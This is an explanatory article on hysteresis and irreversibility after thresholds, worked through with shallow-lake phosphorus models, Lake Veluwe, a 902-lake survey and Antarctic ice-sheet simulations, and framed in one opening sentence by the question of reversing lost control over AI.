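# Hysteresis and Irreversibility After a Threshold Is Crossed, and Whether Loss of Control over AI Could Be Reversed

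## When undoing a cause does not undo its effect

A system shows hysteresis when its present condition depends on its past as well as on the forces now acting on it. The physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the word in 1881 to describe magnets. Iron in a strong magnetic field becomes a magnet and remains one after the field is gone. Undoing the magnetism requires heating the iron or applying a field in the opposite direction. Ecologists have since found similar behaviour in lakes, reefs and woodlands, and climate scientists look for it in ice sheets. It also bears on whether people who lost control over artificial intelligence (AI) systems could regain it just by making those systems less capable or taking them out of use.

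A light switch shows how an effect can outlast its cause. The driver is the outside variable that pushes a system, here the force of a finger on the lever. The state is the condition that the driver changes, here the position of the lever. A gentle push moves the lever slightly, and it springs back when the finger lets go. A harder push passes a threshold, the value of the driver at which the system can no longer stay in its current state, and the lever snaps over and turns on the light. When the finger lets go this time, the force returns to zero, but the light stays on until someone pushes the lever the other way.

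A spring inside the switch pushes the lever away from the middle, towards whichever side it is already on. This is a self-reinforcing feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. The spring gives the switch two alternative stable states, because "on" and "off" can each persist under the same force. If the finger lets go anywhere on the "on" side of the middle, the lever ends up at "on", and those positions make up the basin of attraction of "on". A lever balanced exactly at the middle would also stay put, but the slightest knock would send it to one side or the other.

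### Once round the loop

*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) sets out the general theory for living systems. Its central graph has the driver on the horizontal axis and the state on the vertical axis. For each value of the driver, a curve marks the levels at which the state would stay put. In some systems the curve slopes gently. In others it is nearly flat, then steep over a narrow range, then nearly flat again. The troublesome curve folds back on itself in an S (a mirrored S if the desirable state is at the top), so part of the driver's range has three resting levels instead of one.

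The top and bottom stretches of the S are stable branches. The stretch between them is unstable, like the balanced lever, and forms the border between the two basins. A state just above this border climbs to the top branch, and a state just below it sinks to the bottom one. The unstable stretch has a fold at each end, where a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear.

Suppose the folds lie at driver values of 3 and 8, and the system starts on the top branch with the driver at 2. The driver rises to 5, then to 7, and the state hardly changes, so someone watching only the state would see little cause for alarm. At 8 the top branch ends, and the state drops to the bottom branch because there is no longer a resting level nearby. People then bring the driver back to 7, and later to 5, but the state stays on the bottom branch. It jumps back up only at 3, where the bottom branch ends.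 Anywhere between 3 and 8, the system can be on either branch, depending on its history.

According to *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025), forest turns to savanna when rainfall drops to about 1,500 millimetres a year, but savanna turns to forest only when it rises to about 2,000. The loop runs the other way here because the damage comes from too little of the driver, rainfall. A place with 1,800 millimetres could be either, depending on its history. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that regular fires keep savanna open, while a closed forest canopy suppresses the grass that would spread them. It also notes the objection that places with the same rainfall may differ in other ways, and that those differences, rather than history, might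 explain which places have forest.

### Why a threshold is not enough

Water in a tray freezes at zero degrees and melts at very nearly the same temperature, so the change is abrupt and large but reverses when the temperature does. Abruptness and irreversibility are separate properties, though the phrase "tipping point" tends to suggest both. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) starts by defining a tipping point as a small change in conditions that leads to a significant change in the system, and treats abruptness and irreversibility as further criteria that many authors add.

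Hysteresis requires something that sustains the new state after the driver falls. Paige and colleagues regard self-reinforcing feedback as necessary for this, but feedback alone doesn't guarantee hysteresis, because the outcome depends on its strength. Suppose that a fall of one unit in the state causes a further fall of half a unit, which causes a further quarter, and so on. The falls add up to two units. The feedback has doubled the effect of the original push, but the total is finite and goes away when the push does. If each fall causes another nine-tenths as large, the total is ten units and the curve looks like a cliff, but there is still only one resting level for each value of the driver. If each fall causes a larger one, the sum has no limit. The state then keeps falling until some other process stops it, and the curve has folded. Scheffer and colleagues likewise note that demonstrating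 a feedback is consistent with anything from a smooth response to pronounced hysteresis. For example, shallow lakes can show a wide hysteresis loop, while deeper ones may respond smoothly.

In some African woodlands, feedback was strong enough to preserve a change after its cause had gone. Grazing animals easily destroy tree seedlings but cannot destroy adult trees. From the 1890s, a cattle plague and elephant hunting kept grazer numbers low in parts of Botswana and Tanzania for a few decades, which let trees grow up. When grazer numbers recovered, the animals could not remove the established woodland. The adult trees also shaded out grass, which stopped fires from spreading.

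### Four responses to a restored driver

When a driver has risen, done its damage and come back to its old value, the state may respond in four ways.

| Response | State with the driver held at its old value | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt return | Back at its old level almost at once | The outward and return paths coincide |
| Lag | Displaced, but moving back | The state reaches its old level if the driver stays put for long enough |
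| Hysteresis | At rest at a different level | The state returns only after the driver falls further, past a second threshold |
| No return | At rest at a different level | The state stays there even at the lowest value the driver can take |

The last two rows can be told apart only by pushing the driver to the end of its range and waiting. Sometimes a return fold exists in theory but lies at a value the driver cannot reach. Trees in a cloud forest draw water out of passing clouds, so felling them can leave the ground too dry for the forest to grow back, as Scheffer and colleagues describe. Stopping all felling would not then restore the forest, and felling cannot go below zero. In other cases nothing remains from which the old state could regrow, as when a species dies out. Both are absorbing states, which no setting of the driver can reverse. Other measures might still help in the first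 case, since people could in principle replant and water a cloud forest, but an extinct species leaves nothing to restock from.

Lag and hysteresis are harder to tell apart, partly because "hysteresis" comes from a Greek word for lagging behind. Physicists often call a loop "dynamic hysteresis" if it comes from delay and vanishes when the driver changes very slowly, and "static hysteresis" if it remains even then. *Dynamic hysteresis and transitions controlled by asymmetry in potential* (2025) uses the terms this way. In the table, "hysteresis" means only the static kind.

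That difference supplies a test. Rabbah and Chow (2020), in *The Impact of Multistability on Hysteresis Arising in Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, move the driver up and down in a regular cycle, plot the state against it, and repeat the cycle more and more slowly. If the loop persists, the system has hysteresis. If it flattens into a single line, the loop was only lag. Their simplest case shows why. Let the state x change at the rate

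dx/dt = ax + U,

where U is the driver, held constant, and a is a fixed number other than zero. The state stops changing only where ax + U = 0, which means at x = −U/a. Each setting of the driver has exactly one resting level, so the system cannot have hysteresis, however wide a loop it traces when the driver moves fast.

The same equation shows how a short record can make a slow recovery look like no recovery. If a = −0.1, a value from one of their simulations, and time is measured in years, the gap between the state and its old level halves about every seven years after the driver returns to its old value. Two years of measurements would catch only 18 per cent of the recovery. Ordinary variation from year to year could hide a change that small, and an observer might well conclude that the system was stuck in its new state. After thirty years the gap would be 95 per cent closed.

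A driver may also have fallen far enough for recovery while the record still shows none. Just beyond a fold, the resting level no longer exists, but the forces on the state still nearly cancel, so it may change very slowly for a long time. Hastings and colleagues call such episodes long transients and note that they can be mistaken for a stable condition until the system suddenly shifts, with no recent change in the driver to explain it. Slow change can also be useful, since a brief overshoot, in which the driver temporarily passes a threshold, does not necessarily tip a slow system such as an ice sheet.

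Experimenters have tested for alternative stable states by raising and lowering the driver to see whether the system jumps at different values in each direction, by knocking the state away from its resting level to see whether it recovers, and by starting similar systems in different states to see whether they stay apart. *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) reviewed 35 such experiments from ecology. Thirteen demonstrated alternative stable states, eight showed their absence, and fourteen were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. To count as stable, a state had to last at least one full turnover of the longest-lived species involved, which is quick for a flask of microbes but takes longer than a scientific career for a forest. Only one experiment, on baker's yeast, had conclusively traced the jumps in both directions.

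Ten of twelve conclusive laboratory tests found alternative states, compared with three of nine in the field. Schröder and colleagues could not tell whether such states are rarer in nature or only harder to detect there. *Experimental support for alternative attractors on coral reefs* later reported field experiments at Moorea in French Polynesia that found hysteresis in the relationship between grazing and seaweed. Under the conditions at the time, seaweed could persist in the lagoon but not on the outer reef, where the level of grazing was outside the range in which hysteresis occurs. Paige and colleagues still judge that the full pattern is rarely visible within the time ecologists can observe.

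### Two ways back

*Alternative stable states in ecology* (Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington, 2003) represents the state of an ecosystem as a ball in a landscape with two valleys. The ball can move to the other valley in two ways. Changing the driver can tilt the landscape until the ball's valley disappears, or acting on the state directly can push the ball over the hill between the valleys.

The first way back is to lower the driver past the second fold, to 3 in the example above. The state then returns to the top branch without direct intervention, because the valley it was sitting in no longer exists. Once it has returned, the driver can rise again to 5 or 6 without causing a new collapse, provided there is no large shock. The drawback is that the driver has to be cut by the full distance between the folds, which may be far more than anyone planned for when the cuts began.

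The second way is to move the state itself across the unstable branch, after which feedback carries it the rest of the way. In turbid shallow lakes, fish help keep the water murky by stirring up the bottom and eating the small animals that graze on algae. Whole-lake experiments have shown that temporarily removing a large share of the fish can bring back lasting clear water. This "shock therapy" works, according to Scheffer and colleagues, only if the nutrient level is not too high. The folded curve shows why. With the driver above 8, there is no upper branch for the state to settle on, so any improvement fades. At 7 the upper branch exists, but its basin is shallow, so the state must be moved a long way and a small disturbance could bring it down again. At 4 a small move is enough, and the result withstands larger disturbances. A cut in the driver that is too small to bring the state back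 can still make a direct intervention much easier.

A shock can also push the state across the border in the harmful direction before the driver reaches its threshold. On Caribbean reefs, fishing had removed many of the fish that eat algae, and sea urchins had taken over the grazing. Then a disease killed most of the urchins, and algae overgrew the coral. The years of fishing had already shrunk the basin, though the disease was easier to notice.

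Either way back may become harder or impossible over time. Paige and colleagues warn that a system in its degraded state may lose species or interactions that once maintained the desired state. The return fold can then move further away while people wait, so a cut in the driver that would have been enough early on may be too small later.

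## Polluted lakes: trapped in a new state, or only slow to recover

Lakes turn green when sewage and farm runoff load them with nutrients, above all phosphorus, a process ecologists call eutrophication. Treatment plants and limits on fertiliser can cut the inflow, yet many lakes have stayed green for years after such cuts. Such a lake may be in a second stable state, or it may be recovering slowly. Ecologists have debated this mostly for shallow lakes, where enough light can reach the bottom for plants to grow.

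In a clear shallow lake, plants cover much of the bottom. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how they keep the water clear by holding the sediment down, taking up nutrients and sheltering zooplankton, the tiny animals that eat algae. Extra nutrients feed the algae, which shade the plants until they die. Waves and bottom-feeding fish then stir up the bare mud, and fish eat the zooplankton that have lost their shelter. The water gets even darker, so new plants cannot establish themselves.

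The mud can also keep a lake green by releasing phosphorus that it stored during the polluted years. Dead algae sink and rot, which uses up oxygen near the bottom, and sediment without oxygen releases phosphorus more easily. That phosphorus feeds the next crop of algae. A treatment plant built in 1973 cut the phosphorus entering Shagawa Lake in Minnesota by 80 per cent. According to a case summary by Meyers, the lake still had oxygen-free conditions in 1981 because of the phosphorus in its sediment. At Lake 227, an experimental lake in Canada, researchers found much of the added phosphorus stored in reactive forms. *The lasting legacy of phosphorus buried in lakes* (Shultz, 2020) reports that the lake could stay green for years with no new supply.

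### One equation, three kinds of lake

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, sorted lakes into reversible, hysteretic and irreversible ones, according to how they respond to a cut in phosphorus inflow. Their model has become the standard one. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, write it in a form with only two adjustable numbers:

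dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²).

Here x, the state, is the phosphorus in the water, and a, the driver, is the inflow. The term bx is the rate at which phosphorus settles to the bottom, flows out or passes into other living things. The last term is release from the sediment, which is close to zero in clean water, rises steeply as the water gets dirtier, and levels off at 1. The units are scaled so that release is half its maximum when x = 1.

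The state rests where gains and losses balance, which means where

a = bx − x²/(1 + x²).

This curve folds if release ever grows faster than removal as phosphorus rises. Each extra unit of phosphorus raises removal by b and release by 2x/(1 + x²)². The increase in release is largest at x = 1/√3 (about 0.58), where it equals 3√3/8 (about 0.65). If b is greater than 0.65, removal always grows faster than release, so each inflow has exactly one resting level and the lake is reversible. If b is smaller, release grows faster than removal over part of the range, and the curve has two folds.

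The other boundary comes from setting the inflow to zero. A lake can then stay dirty only if release alone balances removal, which requires b = x/(1 + x²). The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.5, at x = 1. So if b is above 0.5, the dirty state disappears at some positive inflow, and a large enough cut in inflow will clear the lake. If b is 0.5 or less, the dirty state persists even with no inflow.

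| Removal rate b | Inflow at which a clear lake turns | Inflow at which a turbid lake clears | Cut needed from the turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | No jump | No jump | None beyond the original rise |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 73% |
| 0.48 | 0.062 | −0.020 | Impossible |

At b = 0.48 the return fold lies at a negative inflow, which cutting the inflow cannot reach, so the dirty state is absorbing. With zero inflow, the lake can rest at x = 0 or x = 1.33, and the border between the two basins of attraction lies at x = 0.75. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, which uses a version of the same model, calls that border the critical phosphorus threshold. People could still rescue the lake by raising b above 0.5 or by bringing x below 0.75, for example by binding or dredging out phosphorus.

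Lakes on either side of that boundary would be hard to tell apart in the field. The number b combines the removal rate, the maximum rate of release, and the phosphorus level at which release is half its maximum. If the maximum rate of release rises by about 8 per cent, b falls from 0.52 to 0.48, and no cut can clear a lake that a large cut could have cleared before. Mäler and colleagues note that estimates of these quantities vary considerably between lakes. The quantities can also change within one lake. Lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describe how phosphorus building up in the mud weakens the clear state and strengthens the turbid one.

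The equation also treats the sediment as a store of phosphorus that never runs down. In a real lake with no phosphorus coming in, water leaving through the outlet carries some of the phosphorus away, and some of the rest ends up buried too deep to return. The maximum rate of release should then fall over the decades, which raises b and may eventually carry it past 0.5. A lake that is permanently trapped in the equation might therefore be trapped only until its store runs down. Its change could look irreversible over thirty years even if it would recover within three hundred.

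A reversible lake has no second state to be trapped in, but it can still recover slowly. Near a resting level, a small disturbance dies away at a rate equal to b minus the slope of the release term. At b = 0.66, that rate is about 0.01 where the release term is steepest, compared with 0.66 in very clean water.

Mäler and colleagues used the model to ask how much pollution a community should allow if it values both farming and clear water. With b = 0.60 and the weights they chose, the best inflow is 0.100, only 2 per cent below the point at which the lake turns turbid. If two communities share the lake and each pursues its own interests, they may settle at a total of 0.101 with clear water, or at 0.211 with turbid water. If they are stuck at 0.211 and then agree to cooperate, a cut to 0.100 would leave the lake turbid. They would have to go below 0.090, wait for the water to clear, and then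 return to 0.100.

### Lake Veluwe

Dutch engineers created Lake Veluwe in 1957 while reclaiming land from a larger lake. It covers about 30 square kilometres and averages 1.5 metres deep. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) traces its decline and recovery through more than thirty years of records.

In the early 1960s the water was clear, and stoneworts, which are algae that grow like rooted plants, covered more than half of the bottom. Some were still there in 1969, when total phosphorus had passed 0.20 milligrams per litre, but they vanished soon afterwards. In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus inflow from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Phosphorus and algae in the water soon fell to roughly a quarter of their peak levels, but the water stayed murky. Stoneworts returned to the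 shallowest parts around 1990, when phosphorus was below 0.10 milligrams per litre, and the whole lake was clear from 1996. The stoneworts disappeared at more than twice the phosphorus level at which they came back.

Ibelings and colleagues attribute Lake Veluwe's slow recovery mostly to mud that wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up. The loss of the lake's plants therefore seems to have delayed recovery much more than the feedback that the standard equation describes, in which the sediment releases phosphorus.

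Other things changed between the decline and the recovery. From 1979 the managers flushed the lake each winter with water that was low in phosphorus. A run of cold winters in the mid-1980s helped end the dominance of a bloom-forming cyanobacterium that thrives in murky water. Nitrogen levels fell. Between 1993 and 1998, commercial fishing removed about 30 kilograms of bream per hectare each year, and the stock fell from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. Zebra mussels then came back in large numbers and filtered the water.

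Any of these could have shifted the phosphorus level at which plants can live. Milan, Albrecht and colleagues (2022), in *Clockwise hysteresis of diatoms in response to nutrient dynamics during eutrophication*, use the term "pseudo-hysteresis" for a loop that comes from a second driver. Their study of the very deep Lake Constance shows that the choice of phosphorus measurement can also create a loop. Phosphorus there rose from below 10 micrograms per litre in the early 1950s to 87 in the late 1970s, and was back at 10 or below in the 2000s. Diatoms, a group of algae that leave glassy shells in the sediment, recovered quickly. Plotted against phosphorus in the whole lake, they trace a loop in the opposite direction from a trapped lake's, because they recovered earlier than the whole-lake level would predict. This is probably because diatoms live near the surface, where phosphorus fell sooner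 than in the much larger volume of water below.

Lag could also account for the two numbers from Lake Veluwe. Stoneworts might be able to live at any phosphorus level below 0.20 but need ten years to recolonise, because they must first rebuild a stock of spores and fragments in the mud. If phosphorus kept falling during those years, the plants would reappear at 0.10 even though there is no second threshold there. To rule this out, someone would have had to hold phosphorus at about 0.15 for a decade or two and see whether the plants returned, which would have been hard for lake managers to justify because it meant delaying the cleanup.

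The records also have weaknesses. Nobody measured stonewort cover before 1969, so Ibelings and colleagues estimated it from counts of the birds that eat stoneworts. They estimated phosphorus for 1967 from a different measure of pollution.

The best evidence for two stable states at Lake Veluwe is spatial. For several years, clear water above the stonewort beds lay beside murky water over the deeper parts, with a sharp boundary between them, and the clear patches recovered quickly after a storm. Both parts had the same phosphorus supply, but the clear parts were shallower, so more light reached the bottom there, which makes the comparison imperfect. Ibelings and colleagues accept that field data alone cannot prove cause and effect.

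### Why taking out fish can work

As the folded curve showed, removing fish for a time can bring lasting clear water if the nutrient level is low enough. The standard equation quantifies this effect. Mäler and colleagues treat a change in the fish as a change in b, because different fish alter how much phosphorus stays in circulation.

Suppose a lake with b = 0.52 turned turbid when its inflow reached 0.08, and its managers have since cut the inflow to 0.05. At this inflow the lake has two stable states, a clear one at x = 0.13 and a turbid one at x = 1.31, with the boundary between their basins at 0.58. The lake stays in the turbid state, and to clear it by cuts alone, the managers would have to get the inflow below 0.020. If they instead remove enough fish to raise b to 0.60, the turbid state can persist only at inflows of at least 0.090, so x starts to fall. Once x is below 0.58, the lake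 will continue to 0.13 even if the fish return and b goes back to 0.52.

Suppose the managers had instead left the inflow at 0.08. Removing the fish would still clear the water, because 0.08 is below 0.090. But once the fish returned, the clear state could survive only up to an inflow of 0.074, so the lake would turn green again.

The 1979 cut in phosphorus inflow may have made it possible to return Lake Veluwe to a clear state by removing fish. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* reports that a detailed computer model of a shallow lake has two stable states, clear and turbid, when the phosphorus inflow is between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day. Above that range, only the turbid state is stable. The cut took Lake Veluwe from more than 8 to about 2.7 in the same units. This comparison is only suggestive, because the limits differ from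 lake to lake. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, another modelling study, found that they are lower in larger and deeper lakes.

Managers have tried measures of this kind several hundred times in Europe and the United States, by removing fish or adding predators that eat them. Where they did not also cut nutrients, the water typically turned murky again within five to ten years, according to Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*. *Drying out fish ponds, for an entire growth season* (2024) similarly found that water plants dominated in the first year after a pond had been left dry, but algae had taken over by the fourth.

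A longer-lasting change followed the removal of invasive crayfish from Sparkling Lake in Wisconsin. Eight years of trapping cut the catch rate by more than 95 per cent, and native crayfish and sunfish recovered. *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species from the North Temperate Lakes* reports that the invaders were still scarce nearly 15 years after the trapping stopped. Researchers could not determine from statistical models whether the lake had two stable states or had only crossed an ordinary threshold. Managers had also restricted fishing for species that eat crayfish, so the trapping was not the only change.

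Fish removal usually fails in heavily polluted lakes, but this does not settle whether lakes have two stable states, because the clear state should fade above the upper nutrient threshold either way. Only in lakes with nutrients in the middle range should the outcome depend on whether there are two stable states, and those lakes must be followed for longer than the ten years in which failures usually appear. Lake Veluwe looks like such a case, since it was still clear years after the heavy fishing ended in 1998. But by then its phosphorus had fallen to 0.04 to 0.06 milligrams per litre, so low that a clear state may have been the only one possible.

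### What 902 lakes showed

According to the theory, a shallow lake with roughly 0.05 to 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus per litre should be either clear and full of plants or turbid and full of algae, with little in between. Davidson and colleagues tested whether shallow lakes in general fit this prediction. They gathered 2,986 summer averages of nutrient and chlorophyll concentrations from 780 lakes in Denmark and 122 in the United States, all less than three metres deep on average. Chlorophyll is the green pigment that indicates how much algae there is.

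Data from a single summer are of little use, because differences in weather and fish numbers scatter the points widely. Averaging over several years should shrink the scatter towards a single line if each nutrient level has one stable level of algae, or separate the points into two groups if it has two. Davidson and colleagues therefore averaged over more and more years and checked how well one line fitted the data, whether the errors around the line formed two groups, and whether the chlorophyll values did.

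They first tried these tests on simulated lakes. In one simulation all lakes followed the same line. In another, a third of the lakes followed a low line, a third followed a high one, and the rest switched from one to the other. The tests told the two simulations apart.

The real lakes resembled the simulation with one line. Phosphorus explained 44 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll for single summers and 83 per cent for five-year averages, and two groups never appeared. Averaging accounts for only part of that rise, because only 99 lakes had records long enough for a five-year average, and in those lakes phosphorus already explained 70 per cent of the variation in single summers. Still, the fit improved with averaging, which did not happen in the simulation with two states.

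Davidson and colleagues accept that plants, fish and zooplankton affect one another as the theory describes. But they argue that these effects vary from year to year and even out over three to five years, so nutrients determine the result. They also cite a review of 135 reported abrupt shifts in fresh waters, very few of which met strict criteria. In a press release, *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), senior author Daniel Graeber said that adding predatory fish cannot stabilise a lake in the long term because there is no second stable state for it to settle in, at least in temperate climates. A week after publication, the team issued an *Author Correction* that fixed rounding errors in one table and did not change the findings.

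This is strong evidence against the idea that most shallow lakes with moderate nutrient levels are in one of two lasting states with very different amounts of algae. It is much weaker evidence against the two kinds of hysteresis described above, because of what the team measured.

They compared algae with the phosphorus in the water, not with the phosphorus flowing in. In the standard equation, phosphorus in the water is the state variable. If a lake's own sediment keeps it polluted, it has a lot of both phosphorus and algae, so it falls on the same line as the other lakes, and only a comparison with inflow would show that it is stuck.

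They also measured only algae, not plants or water clarity. At Lake Veluwe, algae dropped promptly when phosphorus did, but mud kept the water murky and the plants away for another decade. Judged by chlorophyll alone, the lake would have seemed to be responding well during those years. The amount of algae per unit of phosphorus fell later, once plants and mussels were back, so the tests might have detected some of the change, but not the long delay before it.

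Pooling many lakes will also blur the two clouds of points into each other if each lake jumps at its own nutrient level. The main comparison did not allow for this, because its simulated lakes all shared the same pair of lines. Davidson and colleagues partly addressed the problem by simulating different mixtures of states and by repeating the analysis for a narrower range of nutrients. Most of the pattern held, but that range contained only 27 lakes with five-year averages.

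The findings from Lake Veluwe and the 902 lakes can therefore both be right. Tracking a single lake through decline and recovery can reveal a hysteresis loop, but people tend to write up the dramatic cases and can rarely keep everything else constant. A large survey gives a fair idea of what is typical, but it does not follow any one lake through a full cycle of pollution and clean-up.

Later research has not resolved the disagreement. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) examined nine lakes with long monitoring records and found that many accepted shifts were not jumps at a fold. In contrast, *Foundation species stabilize an alternative eutrophic state in nutrient-disturbed ponds* (2024) reports evidence of a second state in artificial ponds, where researchers could control the nutrients. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026),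 a review, still treats shallow lakes as the standard example of a fold. It cites sediment from one lake that recorded swings between clear and turbid conditions for years before the final change, and a whole-lake experiment in Wisconsin in which fluctuations grew larger and longer-lasting as a shift approached. However, growing fluctuations are weak evidence for a fold, because they are a sign of slower recovery from small disturbances, and the equation with b = 0.66 gives very slow recovery without a fold.

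### Phosphorus that has not arrived yet

If most lakes have only one resting level, Davidson and colleagues suggest that so many stay green after a clean-up because they respond slowly. Long-term studies have found that fish and water plants take 10 to 15 years to respond to a change in nutrients. Fish can live for many years, seeds can stay buried, and soft mud that plants cannot root in takes decades to change.

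The soil around a lake also stores phosphorus, and releases it even more slowly. Stephen Carpenter, who had helped to devise the three categories of lake, modelled this for the farmland around Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where decades of fertiliser and manure had left far more phosphorus in the soil than had yet washed into the water. UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005) gives his estimate that problems could persist for hundreds of years, and that recovery might take a thousand. If half a per cent of what remained in the soil washed out each year, and nobody added any more, half of the original phosphorus would still be there after about 140 years.

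In such a lake, phosphorus keeps flowing in even though farmers have stopped adding it. The lake is not showing hysteresis, because its driver, the phosphorus inflow, has not yet come back down. To keep the phosphorus on land, Carpenter recommended above all reducing soil erosion, and also widening the strips of vegetation beside streams and restoring wetlands.

Phosphorus that leaves the soil slowly can also push a lake over a threshold after people have cut pollution. Carpenter warned that Lake Mendota could shift to an extremely degraded state "even if we shut off the phosphorus tomorrow", because so much was still on its way. If that state were self-sustaining, the slow release would have trapped the lake in it, and the lake might not recover even after the soil had lost its excess phosphorus.

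A later projection for Lake Mendota offers more hope of eventual recovery, but not of a quick one. Paul Hanson and his team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built a computer model from decades of measurements and simulated drastic cuts in phosphorus. Hinterthuer reports in *Researchers Identify Five "Phases of Recovery" for a Nutrient Polluted Lake* that the simulated water became noticeably clearer soon after the cuts, but progress then stalled. Heavy algal growth and oxygen-starved deep water persisted for decades, in some cases for more than a century. Improvement later sped up, then slowed again, and the lake ended up in a better state.

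The simulated lake needed no second, deeper cut in phosphorus, so this is lag rather than hysteresis. However, this is a projection, and nobody has observed a lake for that long after a clean-up. Mendota is also much deeper than Lake Veluwe, so plants on the bottom have less influence over it. Both sides would start by cutting phosphorus, which Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, calls the only method with proven success. They would disagree about a lake that improved a little and then stopped. Most of the simulated improvements lagged behind the fall in phosphorus for the first 40 to 50 years, so thirty years of measurements could show an early gain followed by a long period of little further improvement. A lake stuck in a second stable state might show the same pattern.

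## Ice sheets: how far and how soon warming must be reversed

An ice sheet takes thousands of years to adjust to a new temperature, so scientists can't follow its decline and recovery as ecologists can with a polluted lake over decades. Most of what they know about its recovery comes from computer models. The driver in these models is global temperature, measured in degrees above its pre-industrial level. The state is the volume of ice, measured by how much it would raise the sea if it melted, which is about 58 metres for Antarctica and about 7 for Greenland.

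After warming passes an ice sheet's threshold, people might still be able to save the ice by cooling the climate in time. If the ice is lost, they might be able to regrow it with no such deadline, but that would take much more cooling and might require temperatures below preindustrial levels.

### How ice loss feeds itself

Snow that falls on the interior of Antarctica turns to ice and flows slowly towards the coast under its own weight. Much of this ice rests on a bed below sea level. Near the coast, the ice becomes thin enough to float off the bed at a boundary called the grounding line.

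In much of West Antarctica the bed gets deeper inland. If a warmer ocean melts enough ice to move the grounding line back a few kilometres, the line ends up in deeper water, where only thicker ice can reach the bottom. Thicker ice flows out to sea much faster, so snowfall no longer replaces all the ice that leaves. The ice thins, more of it lifts off the bed, and the line moves back into still deeper water. This retreat, which glaciologists call the marine ice sheet instability, continues without further warming until the line reaches ground that rises inland. A large ice shelf in front of the line can sometimes prevent it by holding back the flow.

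After a collapse, seawater fills the basin the ice occupied. The water stays there even if the ocean cools to the temperature at which the retreat began, and it keeps melting the edge of any ice that advances into the basin. Regrowing the ice can therefore require a colder ocean than preserving it would have.

Ice that rests on higher ground can also speed up its own melting, because air is warmer lower down. *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* (Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which air warms by 8.2 °C for every kilometre of descent. If melting lowers the surface by 100 metres, the surrounding air is 0.8 °C warmer, so the ice melts faster and the surface sinks further. The same effect hinders regrowth, because snow can survive the summer on top of a thick ice sheet in a climate that would melt it on the ground below. The top of an ice sheet three kilometres thick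 is about 25 °C colder than bare ground at its base would be, although the difference shrinks as the bedrock rises after losing the weight of the ice.

### One degree every ten thousand years

Garbe and colleagues warmed a simulated Antarctica by 0.0001 °C a year, or one degree every 10,000 years, until the ice had gone. They then cooled the bare continent at the same rate. Real warming is about 200 times faster, but they chose the slow pace so that the ice sheet's delayed response to temperature would not be mistaken for hysteresis.

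Even this was too fast for the ice to keep up, so at every whole degree the team also held the temperature constant and ran the model until the ice volume settled. At 6 °C, the shrinking and regrowing ice sheets differed by more than 35 metres of sea level while the temperature was changing, and by more than 20 metres once they had settled. So roughly 15 metres of the gap came from lag and about 20 from hysteresis.

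The eventual ice loss per degree rises steeply with warming. Up to 2 °C, each degree eventually raises sea level by 1.3 metres, though the full rise would take thousands of years. Each degree adds 2.4 metres between 2 and 6 °C, and about 10 metres between 6 and 9 °C. These rates add up to roughly 3 metres at 2 °C, 12 metres at 6 °C and 42 metres at 9 °C.

West Antarctica partly collapses at around 2 °C of warming, mainly because of the marine instability. Somewhere between 6 and 9 °C, Antarctica becomes committed to losing more than 70 per cent of its ice, which Garbe and colleagues attribute mostly to the sinking surface in East Antarctica. At about 7 °C, surface melting across the whole ice sheet starts to exceed snowfall. Above 10 °C, almost no ice survives.

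As the climate cools again, West Antarctica does not regain its present extent until the temperature is at least 1 °C below the pre-industrial level. Antarctica's total ice volume is nearly back to its old value at the pre-industrial temperature, but the ice is distributed differently. Someone who tracked only total volume could conclude that the ice sheet had recovered while much of West Antarctica was still open water.

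In the run with gradually changing temperatures, most grounding lines returned close to their old positions only at about 4 °C below pre-industrial. The last ice age was 3 to 4 °C colder than today, and Garbe and colleagues suggest that the present ice sheet may be a legacy of it. If so, the ice sheet would not grow back into its present shape in a pre-industrial climate.

### A wider loop

If an experiment raises the temperature steadily, warming continues while part of the ice sheet is collapsing, so a sudden loss at one temperature looks like a steep but gradual loss over a range of temperatures. In a February 2026 preprint, *Highlighting processes underlying the stability and hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, Swierczek-Jereczek, Alvarez-Solas and colleagues avoided this problem by raising the temperature only while the ice was changing slowly. They held the temperature constant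 whenever the loss exceeded 40 billion tonnes a year, about a quarter of Antarctica's recent rate, so any large loss during a pause had to be self-sustaining.

Researchers found 12 separate collapses on the way to an ice-free Antarctica, nine of them in East Antarctic basins. Each raises sea level by more than half a metre. Stopping the warming at any stage preserves the ice that has not yet collapsed, because no single threshold commits the whole ice sheet to collapse.

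Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues find that the volume of ice lost at each level of warming is close to what Garbe and colleagues found, but they explain the loss differently. They attribute most of the collapses to the marine instability, in East Antarctica as well as West. In their runs, the sinking surface makes the ice more sensitive to warming but never causes a collapse by itself. They point out that a video accompanying the earlier study shows similar abrupt retreats in East Antarctica, but that the steady warming used in that study made them hard to identify as separate events.

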